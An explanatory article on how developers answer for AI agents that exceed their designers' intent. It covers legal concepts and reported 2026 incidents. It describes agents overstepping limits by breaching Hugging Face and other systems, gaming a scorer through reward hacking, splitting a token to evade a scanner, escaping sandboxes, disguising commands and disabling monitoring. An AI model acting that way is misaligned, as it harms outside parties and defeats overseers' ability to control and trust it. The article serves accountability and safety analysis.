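# Developer accountability for AI systems that act beyond their designers' intent

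## What accountability means and who can be held to it

Developer accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how a company that builds an AI system answers for what the system does, including harmful acts that nobody at the company ordered. It draws on moral philosophy, criminal law, the law of civil wrongs and the study of public administration. The subject has become pressing as AI agents have spread. These systems use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent can itself delete files, move money or log in to another company's computers, so its errors can affect people who never chose to use it.

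Several developers reported such cases in 2026. According to Cyprus Mail's *Who pays when autonomous AI agents hack corporate networks?* (2026), Anthropic said its Claude models had breached three companies since April, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, and OpenAI said one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In a later technical report, OpenAI described its models' actions as unintended. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he had no plans to sue but feared attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable, so he evidently meant more by accountability than a lawsuit.

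### Three meanings of one word

People use "accountability" to mean moral responsibility, legal liability or a duty to explain oneself. A developer can have any one of these without the others.

Moral responsibility concerns whether an actor deserves blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out three conditions for it. The actor must have helped to cause the outcome, been able to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee the consequences. Others may rightly blame the actor if it also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally expect. Being a cause is not enough to make an actor blameworthy. The paper defines a cause as any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, so the engineer who left a password in a file and the manager who approved a test may both be causes of the same break-in.

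Legal liability means exposure to a sanction under the law. It often follows blame but doesn't require it. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) gives the standard counterexamples of strict and vicarious liability. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer does for an employee. Conversely, someone who runs a reckless test that happens to hurt nobody may deserve blame without owing anyone compensation.

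The third meaning comes from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament, a regulator or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These might be a fine or only an unpleasant television appearance, but Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information. For the same reason, he says that transparency is not enough. *LAAF* (2026) applies the definition to AI applications and makes explicit the need for a standard against which the forum judges the conduct.

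This definition is demanding, and it is useful for reading company statements. A developer that publishes an account of an incident on its website has been transparent, but whether it has been accountable depends on who can question it further and what happens if its answers are poor. Voluntary arrangements can provide some accountability. Bovens allows that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit, and notes that the body that asks the questions need not be the one that imposes the consequences.

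None of the three meanings fits the AI system itself. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, observes that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or enter into a discussion with it, let alone sanction it. No legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, as Porter and colleagues point out, whereas companies are legal persons and can bear duties. When a customer relied on wrong advice about a fare from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and should answer for the advice itself. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it described as "a remarkable submission", and made Air Canada compensate the customer, according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a panel in Washington that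 lawyers would go after the company, not the model (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

### What counts as an unauthorised action

An unauthorised action is something a system does that its developer neither ordered nor permitted, even if the goal behind it was legitimate. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is assigned to fix a storage overflow and runs a command that wipes the production database, the live data on which a business operates. The agent's permission to free up space did not extend to destroying the database.

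Three neighbouring cases differ from this.

In a malfunction, a component fails to work as it was designed to, such as a loop that should stop after five attempts but never does. An unauthorised action may occur even when every component works correctly. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a hypothetical assistant that hacks a cloud provider to finish a booking. In this example, the browser tool correctly carried out each action that the model had selected.

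Misuse starts with a person who means harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts incidents by this intent, separating malicious operators, who deploy an agent to do damage, from benign operators whose agent does damage anyway. An outsider may also plant instructions in a web page that the agent then follows. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) distinguishes these cases from harmful behaviour that arises from the agent's own limitations, such as faulty reasoning. This distinction matters for accountability because a planted instruction has a human author to hold accountable.

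An intended act can turn out badly, as when a trading agent buys the shares its owner told it to buy and they fall. In such cases, IMDA says, existing law can "look through" the agent to the person who gave the instruction. This becomes difficult when the agent departs from the instruction, because there may be no human intention behind that act.

These definitions are harder to apply in borderline cases because permission is often vague. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) lists the situations that lead an agent to exceed it: an instruction that names an outcome but no stopping point, a tempting item just outside the task, a person without authority who makes the extra step sound reasonable, or a forged approval. It also matters whose permission the agent exceeds. An agent may do more than its user asked while doing only what its developer built it to be able to do.

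Research on everyday agents mostly measures failures from the user's side. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 498 instances (7.5% of its sample) in which an agent went outside the scope of its task, and 276 in which it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 88, it bypassed or disabled a security control. The study counted only 81 needless requests for permission. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classed 261 of 695 cases as boundary violations. In one example, a volunteer rejected a coding agent's proposed contribution to a software project because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Both studies collected failures, so their figures show which kinds of overstepping are common among failures, not how often agents overstep.

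### How a trained system departs from what its makers meant

Developers train an agent rather than writing out its conduct line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system attempts a task and a program or another model scores the result. The training procedure then adjusts the system so that high-scoring conduct becomes more frequent. Over many rounds, this produces skill that nobody specified in detail, and it can also produce conduct that nobody wanted.

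One cause is that a score only stands in for what the developer wants, so an answer copied from the marking sheet may earn as much as an honest one. Engineers call exploiting this gap reward hacking, and OpenAI describes it as a common problem in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. A model with a problem to solve found that other systems had successful but private submissions, and it tried to extract them from the computers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote openly, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning traces, that the purpose was to get round the scanner.

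A second cause is that the agent pursues the task too broadly. OpenAI had the same model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest told entrants to submit through the public code site GitHub, and the model followed the contest's instructions. That required an internet connection it was not supposed to have. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one worked for about an hour until it found a weakness in the sandbox, the sealed-off test environment meant to keep it from outside networks. OpenAI also found that its models grew worse at remembering instructions over long runs. The submission was unauthorised, though it may have done more good than harm, since other contestants went on to use the published method.

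Sometimes the fault lies in the setup rather than the training. According to Cyprus Mail, Meta said that Irregular, an independent company that runs security evaluations for it, had misconfigured a test and inadvertently given a model internet access, and Irregular did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In the published coverage, no court or investigator has confirmed Meta's account. If that account is right, the model used access that a person had given it by mistake.

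These causes combine easily. The GitHub posting depended on conflicting instructions, a persistent model and a flaw in the sandbox, and different people may have been responsible for each.

### The parties and what each controls

The developer is the company that builds and trains the system. A testing contractor evaluates it on the developer's behalf. The deployer puts it to use, the user gives it instructions, and the injured outsider has no part until the harm occurs. IMDA convened more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google, to work out what each party in the chain can influence. Their longer list includes tool makers and firms that assemble agents from other companies' parts, but it omits testing contractors, whose place in the chain is clear from Meta's statement.

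| Party | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training method and data, safety evaluations, built-in guardrails, stated limits on use | How customers instruct the model and what they connect it to, though it can cut off access to a model it hosts |
| Testing contractor | The test environment it sets up, including network connections | How the developer trained the model |
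| Deployer | The agent's permissions and access to data, the choice of task, the points at which a person must approve | The model's underlying behaviour |
| User | Instructions, approvals, and supervision as far as the product allows it | Almost everything beneath the screen |
| Injured outsider | Its own security and where it keeps its data | The agent |

In an internal test, the developer fills several roles in this chain. It is also the deployer, and its own staff write the instructions. The Singapore group was considering agents already in commercial use, and IMDA concedes that control may shift towards the developer with the most advanced systems. That concession is important for the 2026 incidents because several of them began in tests.

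Liability does not always fall on whoever had control. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the driver behind the wheel was held criminally liable, despite what Porter and colleagues call well-documented engineering failures. They use the term "liability sink" for the person nearest the accident who bears the legal consequences of decisions made further up. Contracts can have a similar effect. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term divides losses between provider and customer, but it does not ordinarily bind an outsider who never signed the contract. By the same rule, the outsider cannot ordinarily enforce any promise of safety in it.

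### The legal vocabulary

A civil case is a dispute between parties, usually over loss. In a criminal case the state prosecutes an offence and must generally prove a forbidden act and a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. The same conduct can lead to both kinds of case.

The burden of proof is the duty to establish the facts. A civil claimant in a common-law country must normally show that its version is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Some members of the Singapore group thought an injured party might find the civil burden nearly impossible to meet if they have to show what went wrong inside a trained model. IMDA therefore records proposals for presumptions, which would require the defendant to disprove a point the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

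Civil liability may or may not require fault. In negligence, the main fault-based claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty was meant to prevent. Strict liability applies even if the defendant took reasonable care. Product liability, which makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product, is often strict.

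*What's my role?* (2024) divides the outcomes of legal liability into compensation, legal orders and punishment. Damages compensate the injured party by restoring it, as far as money can, to its earlier position. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Penalties punish, and the money normally goes to the state.

### An invented case: the deleted database

Suppose a travel agency uses an agent that a large developer built and trained. An employee tells it to clear duplicate bookings from the agency's records. Some of those bookings also appear in the reservation system of a hotel company, to which the agency has a login. The login was supposed to allow reading only, but somebody at the agency had requested fuller access months before and forgotten about it. The agent finds what look like duplicates in the hotel's system and deletes the database. The hotel company loses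 two weeks of business. It has a contract with the agency and none with the developer. (Agents have deleted live data in reality: IMDA cites a coding agent that destroyed a company's production database despite safeguards.)

The hotel company could try any of the following:

- a negligence claim against the developer, the travel agency, or both
- a product liability claim against the developer
- a claim that the agency, or the developer, is vicariously liable for what the agent did
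- a claim against the agency for breach of their contract
- a claim under a computer-intrusion statute, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act
- an application for an injunction, for instance to keep the agent out of its systems
- a complaint to a regulator or prosecutor, who could demand an explanation, seek a penalty or bring charges

Guests could also sue the hotel company for poor security if the deletion exposed their personal data, and Cyprus Mail notes that shareholders of a breached company might sue over a fall in its value. Each defendant could then bring claims against the others.

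## What happened in the 2026 incidents

The agent in the invented case was working for a paying business, but several of the real incidents of 2026 began while a developer or its contractor was still training or testing a model. Much of what is known about them comes from the developers. Outside investigators examined the largest incident, and two lawsuits filed in November add allegations that no court has yet tested.

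### The task and the early warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes an exercise by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a target program set up for the purpose. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to public models to measure what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity that followed came from a research model that the company never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers commercially, played a smaller part.

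The trouble had started two months before, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on internet files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages to many agents. Four days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet with help from what they read there. An internal team noticed both the board and the forbidden internet access around that time.

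A more serious warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged probing of the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July, the package service failed under the load. Investigators then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time, and concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

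### From the test environment to Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July through a different, previously unknown flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets or solutions connected to their exercises. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for others to use. The next day, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems for the first time. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of its infrastructure to holding administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of computers managed as one.

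The intrusion continued until 13 July. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of the live servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained working credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private files, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and copied some private data into public repositories. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached a release.

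The attack involved two other services. Agents kept stolen credentials and tools in a customer's account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name. They also broke into a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud-computing service. Modal says its own platform was not compromised, and OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the storage company beyond the misuse of the account.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI drew attention to agents that had gained administrator control over part of the company's own research infrastructure. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack,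 and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, ten days after the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's systems.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But OpenAI's report says that its own alert started the investigation and that information from Hugging Face supplied the link. The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all, but in neither did OpenAI notice the attack while it was happening. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the company has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

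### Who took part and what the attack was for

OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on 8 July. Each was supposed to be isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them used a new message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

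The investigators trace the attack to a flaw in some of the exercises, which were impossible because the weakness that an agent had to exploit could not be used to break into the target. Agents given these exercises began looking for a way to cheat, and within hours of the board's creation they had found out how to produce the correct flag without solving anything. Their reasoning traces, the working notes that a model generates before it acts, show that they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Dozens and then hundreds of agents began looking for a general way to fool the scorer or alter the record.

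The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues conclude that its main purpose seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answer keys. As far as they could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

That conclusion revises the first public accounts, such as Fortune's (2026) report on 29 July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

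The agents also divided the work among themselves. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Some agents risked their own exercise by running experiments to gather information for the others. The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, and anyone reading a single agent's log would have seen only a fragment of the attack.

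These findings are the best independent evidence on any of the 2026 incidents, though they have limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, an agent had at some point disguised the command it was running, though only on a small scale. OpenAI set the period under study and could remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

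The investigation did not cover the events in May or OpenAI's response, and the investigators did not check OpenAI's report. The account of missed warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI, although the size of the group and its apparent motive have outside support. That account is more credible because the company was describing its own failures, but the list of warnings may be incomplete.

### Anthropic, Meta and the government tests

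The three breaches that Anthropic reported also happened during cybersecurity tests, which had been misconfigured. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, and the earliest test took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The breaches involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

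According to an Associated Press item carried by SHOOTonline, Meta disclosed its own case on 6 August, the test that Irregular had misconfigured. Irregular was also the contractor in a case involving Google, so a mistake in one contractor's methods could affect several developers' tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also recorded unsanctioned actions. It counted 19 in 10 of 122 test runs, which means that agents overstepped in about 8% of runs. The companies' disclosures don't include a comparable total. Because the institute's rate comes from tests, it is weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

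### Cases that came to light from September onwards

In September, news organisations reported that an OpenAI agent had got into the Australian government's website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A later section covers the delay in telling Australia. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the fund and three other groups brought against five developers, describes the incident as unauthorised access to a healthcare database. It also alleges that an agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. The complaint's opening list puts the two incidents side by side, although the second is described only as an attempt.

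Two further items on that list concern Anthropic's models, and neither resembles the Hugging Face intrusion. In one, a model submitted a false report to the police in Philadelphia. ABC News, which the complaint cites, reported on 12 October that officials had linked the report to an unsolved murder. The alleged harm did not depend on stolen data or damaged computers, because a false tip can waste police time or throw suspicion on an innocent person even if the agent used an ordinary public form. In the other, Claude got past a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote-count data.

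In early October, OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the state's complaint as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The article describes no harm to outsiders in that case, but the case affects how much weight to give any count of incidents, since such counts depend on monitoring.

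Another October report concerned Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the Canadian developer Cohere said the model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandbox test. This is one company's claim about a competitor's product, and it describes only an attempted upload.

### Open doors and broken barriers

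The table compares the main cases. The entries for OpenAI's tests come from its technical report, and those for Anthropic and Meta come from the companies' disclosures. The Australian entry is an allegation. Where the discovery date is uncertain, the last column gives the date the case became public.

| Developer and case | Assigned task | What was reached | Known harm | Who discovered it | How long discovery took |
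|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal package service, from 26 June | Cybersecurity exercises | Administrator control of the service | Outage on 4 July | OpenAI | One day to the first alert, nine to find the takeover |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Cybersecurity exercises | Live servers, credentials, private data and code | Loss of private data and credentials | Hugging Face, with OpenAI later tracing it to its own agents | Public after five days, traced after nine |
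| OpenAI: its own research infrastructure, from 9 July | Cybersecurity exercises | Administrator control of a cluster | Possible exposure of some internal systems to the internet | OpenAI | Ten days from the first attack |
| Anthropic: three organisations, from April | Cybersecurity tests | Systems of three organisations | Malicious package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic disclosed it | Public on 30 July |
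| Meta: one company | Cybersecurity test run by Irregular | Systems of another company | Intrusion into that company | Meta disclosed it | Public on 6 August |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | — | Government health database | Unauthorised access | — | Public by 23 September |

Anthropic and Meta say a misconfiguration gave their models internet access, so by their account the models did not have to break out of anything to get online. Both companies say the models then entered other parties' systems. The misconfiguration does not explain that step, because internet access is not permission to enter those systems. A correct configuration might have prevented the harm without changing how the models would behave the next time they were online.

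At OpenAI, the agents bypassed a working restriction. On 9 July, network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way round them. The GitHub posting described in the previous section was the same kind of incident, with much milder consequences.

Some of what happened at OpenAI falls between these two. To build the first message board, agents used credentials that OpenAI had given them for another purpose, and did not need to exploit any flaw. In one of the May training runs, the agents were allowed controlled access to the internet, but one of them used a stranger's exposed credential without authorisation to search for a file.

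OpenAI's choices also made the barriers easier to overcome. Many test runs shared credentials, and OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off. California's complaint calls the environment "flawed and exploitable" and the attack entirely foreseeable. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model act as its developer intends) as much as a failure of security. A claimant might rely on either the alignment failure, which lies in how OpenAI trained the model, or the security failure, which lies in how it built the test environment.

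### The count of more than 80

California says in its complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this figure is higher than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers have found. OpenAI told NPR in a statement that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the passages NPR quotes, the company neither confirms nor disputes the number.

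It is unclear which events are included in the number. The complaint refers to losing control of agents, while a statement from the Attorney General's office, quoted by The Vanguard, calls the attack on Hugging Face "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". These could be different things. An agent that posts its results on a public website against instructions has escaped its developer's control, but few people would call that a cyberattack. If the total includes such cases, far fewer than 80 may have harmed anyone.

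The count also doesn't show how large each incident was. If the attack on Hugging Face counts as one incident, that entry covers about 700 agents and several days of activity, while another might cover one agent that spent a few minutes outside its permitted network. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of test runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments in July, so 80 incidents might be a small share of its tests, but that share could still include very serious harm.

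For similar reasons, the figure does not show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than its competitors' models. A developer that searches its old logs carefully will find more incidents than one that does not, and two developers may define an incident differently. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs refers to reports that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. That range is far too wide for a single, consistent definition of an incident.

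The incidents could be less alarming than the reported total suggests, but there could also be more of them. OpenAI can report only the incidents it has found, and its own agents were able to turn off some of the monitoring. Knowing the date of each incident, the task, the systems reached and the harm done would settle most of these questions. Attorney General Rob Bonta says the scope of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI has not answered his office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so.

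## Checks inside the company before and during a test

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents in the ExploitGym test were probing the internal network, and they let the test continue. It matters whether they broke a rule or had no rule to follow, although a court might treat either as evidence of carelessness. A developer applies a series of controls to a test like this, from measuring the risk to reviewing what went wrong. OpenAI has rewritten many of these controls since July, and the changes indicate where it thinks the gaps were.

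### Measuring the risk

Developers use safety frameworks to set out which risks they measure and what they must do when a model reaches a given level of risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical levels for cyber capability. According to OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the capabilities and safeguards of its most advanced models and makes recommendations to its leadership. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this work. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, relies on Risk Reports and on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe planned safety work.

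ExploitGym is part of this first step because its results help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs before release. The test therefore has to run before anyone knows how dangerous the model is.

The written rules focused on models that customers would use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, covers models deployed externally and "in some cases" models used internally. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that went beyond the law. But the July attack came mostly from an internal research model, and in August the company conceded that its approach needed to extend beyond the current framework.

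Anthropic has a similar gap. It says it will check a sample of the training data and rewards behind its main models for serious conflicts with the principles it has published for Claude, but it plans to extend this work to internal-only models later.

### Approving the run

OpenAI treated the July evaluation as routine testing, even though it had discovered the takeover of its package service only two days before restarting its cyber tests.

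The company has since begun to adopt safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, applies the idea before deployment, during training. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

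*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes how OpenAI's guidelines require a training run to be reviewed. The training team writes a safety case arguing that its alignment work, containment and monitoring make the run safe enough. Another employee then writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the argument, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The executive in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published the guidelines.

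An individual veto is a stronger check than a majority vote, since one worried reviewer can stop a run. But all the reviewers are senior people at OpenAI and have an interest in its progress. The dissent report may do more good, because it gives somebody the job of finding faults that a busy team would overlook. The impossible exercises in ExploitGym were such a fault. OpenAI found after the attack that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. If a reviewer had asked about unsolvable exercises beforehand, OpenAI might have removed them and so given the agents much less reason to cheat.

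It is less clear whether the new rules would have required such a review. OpenAI wrote the September guidelines for training runs, but the July attack happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An ExploitGym run takes place in the research stage, before either review. OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

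### Preparing the test environment

Before July, OpenAI ran each test in an isolated container and controlled its network access separately. Some tasks had limited web access and others had none. But many runs depended on the same package service, so a flaw in it could defeat the isolation of all of them.

When engineers rebuilt the service after the July outage, they removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the routes that agents had used. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but agents were online again within two days of the rebuild. The engineers had fixed only the weakness they knew about, and the tests still depended on the same service.

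OpenAI had also left out safeguards that might have helped. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and supporting software from its commercial products, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some settings. Measuring a model's full hacking ability requires switching off the filters that block hacking. It is less clear why the test also had to omit instructions to stay within bounds, unless those instructions would have lowered the score.

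OpenAI had tightened its controls by mid-August, but in September an agent in a training run still got past the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. By November, the company had concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access. It now places several separate barriers around them and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

### Monitoring

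Software can supervise an agent by reading its reasoning traces and actions and alerting a person to anything suspicious. OpenAI had such monitors before July but did not use them on every run that involved tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the monitors mainly covered internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs. The technical report, published eight days later, says they mainly covered internal coding, not research work. The difference matters because agents began leaving each other notes during training runs in May. If those runs were monitored, either the monitors did not flag the notes or nobody acted on the alerts.

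OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and also found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training continued.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the more powerful model that followed, it monitors all use that involves tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which is a substantial amount for a developer short of computing power.

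OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its detection methods using what it had learned from the attack, so the claim is weak evidence of how those methods would handle an unfamiliar incident.

### Deciding to stop

The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, so the failure that day was an error of judgement. OpenAI is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause a test or isolate a system, which suggests these powers were unclear at the time.

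Under the current rule, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a call to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule they would have been expected to pause it if OpenAI had classed the alert as critical. Under the September guidelines, training is also meant to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

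The events of 19 July show the value of a quick stop. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents used stolen login details to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of the machine they were running on. A pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents stole those secrets.

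To stop a model, a developer also has to find every copy of it. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had ended, but on 29 July they found another version still running and shut it down. OpenAI was still building a tool that could halt tests across the whole company.

### Reviewing what happened

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the attack, with help from outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, hired to assist its lawyers. It says its remedies have gone through its established safety governance.

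The METR investigation was more independent, but it barely covered the decisions described above. OpenAI included the period from 26 June onwards in the investigation's scope, yet virtually all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed were from 7 July or later. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing were affected by concern that the report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders investigate. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have this concern, because they would not need a developer's invitation.

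METR had already recommended that developers log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It would prefer independent researchers to carry out these investigations or at least review them.

### The training pauses

OpenAI stopped or restricted work on its models several times in 2026. The table gives the company's stated reasons and conditions. The restart date of 28 August comes from *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September.

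| When | What OpenAI stopped | Stated reason | What ended the pause, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Internal access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures that earlier evaluations had not caught | New evaluations, closer monitoring and more control for users, after which limited access returned |
| From 25 July | Training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it | The attack | Case-by-case approval under tighter controls |
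| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | The attack, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Smaller runs and evaluations to check the model's behaviour |
| From September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | The agent that queried a public chatbot | OpenAI's confidence that it has additional safeguards |

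The pause in access to the long-task model had the clearest ending. OpenAI had specific failures to study, and it built new evaluations from them before letting staff use the model again. The September condition is much vaguer, and OpenAI itself decides when that condition is met.

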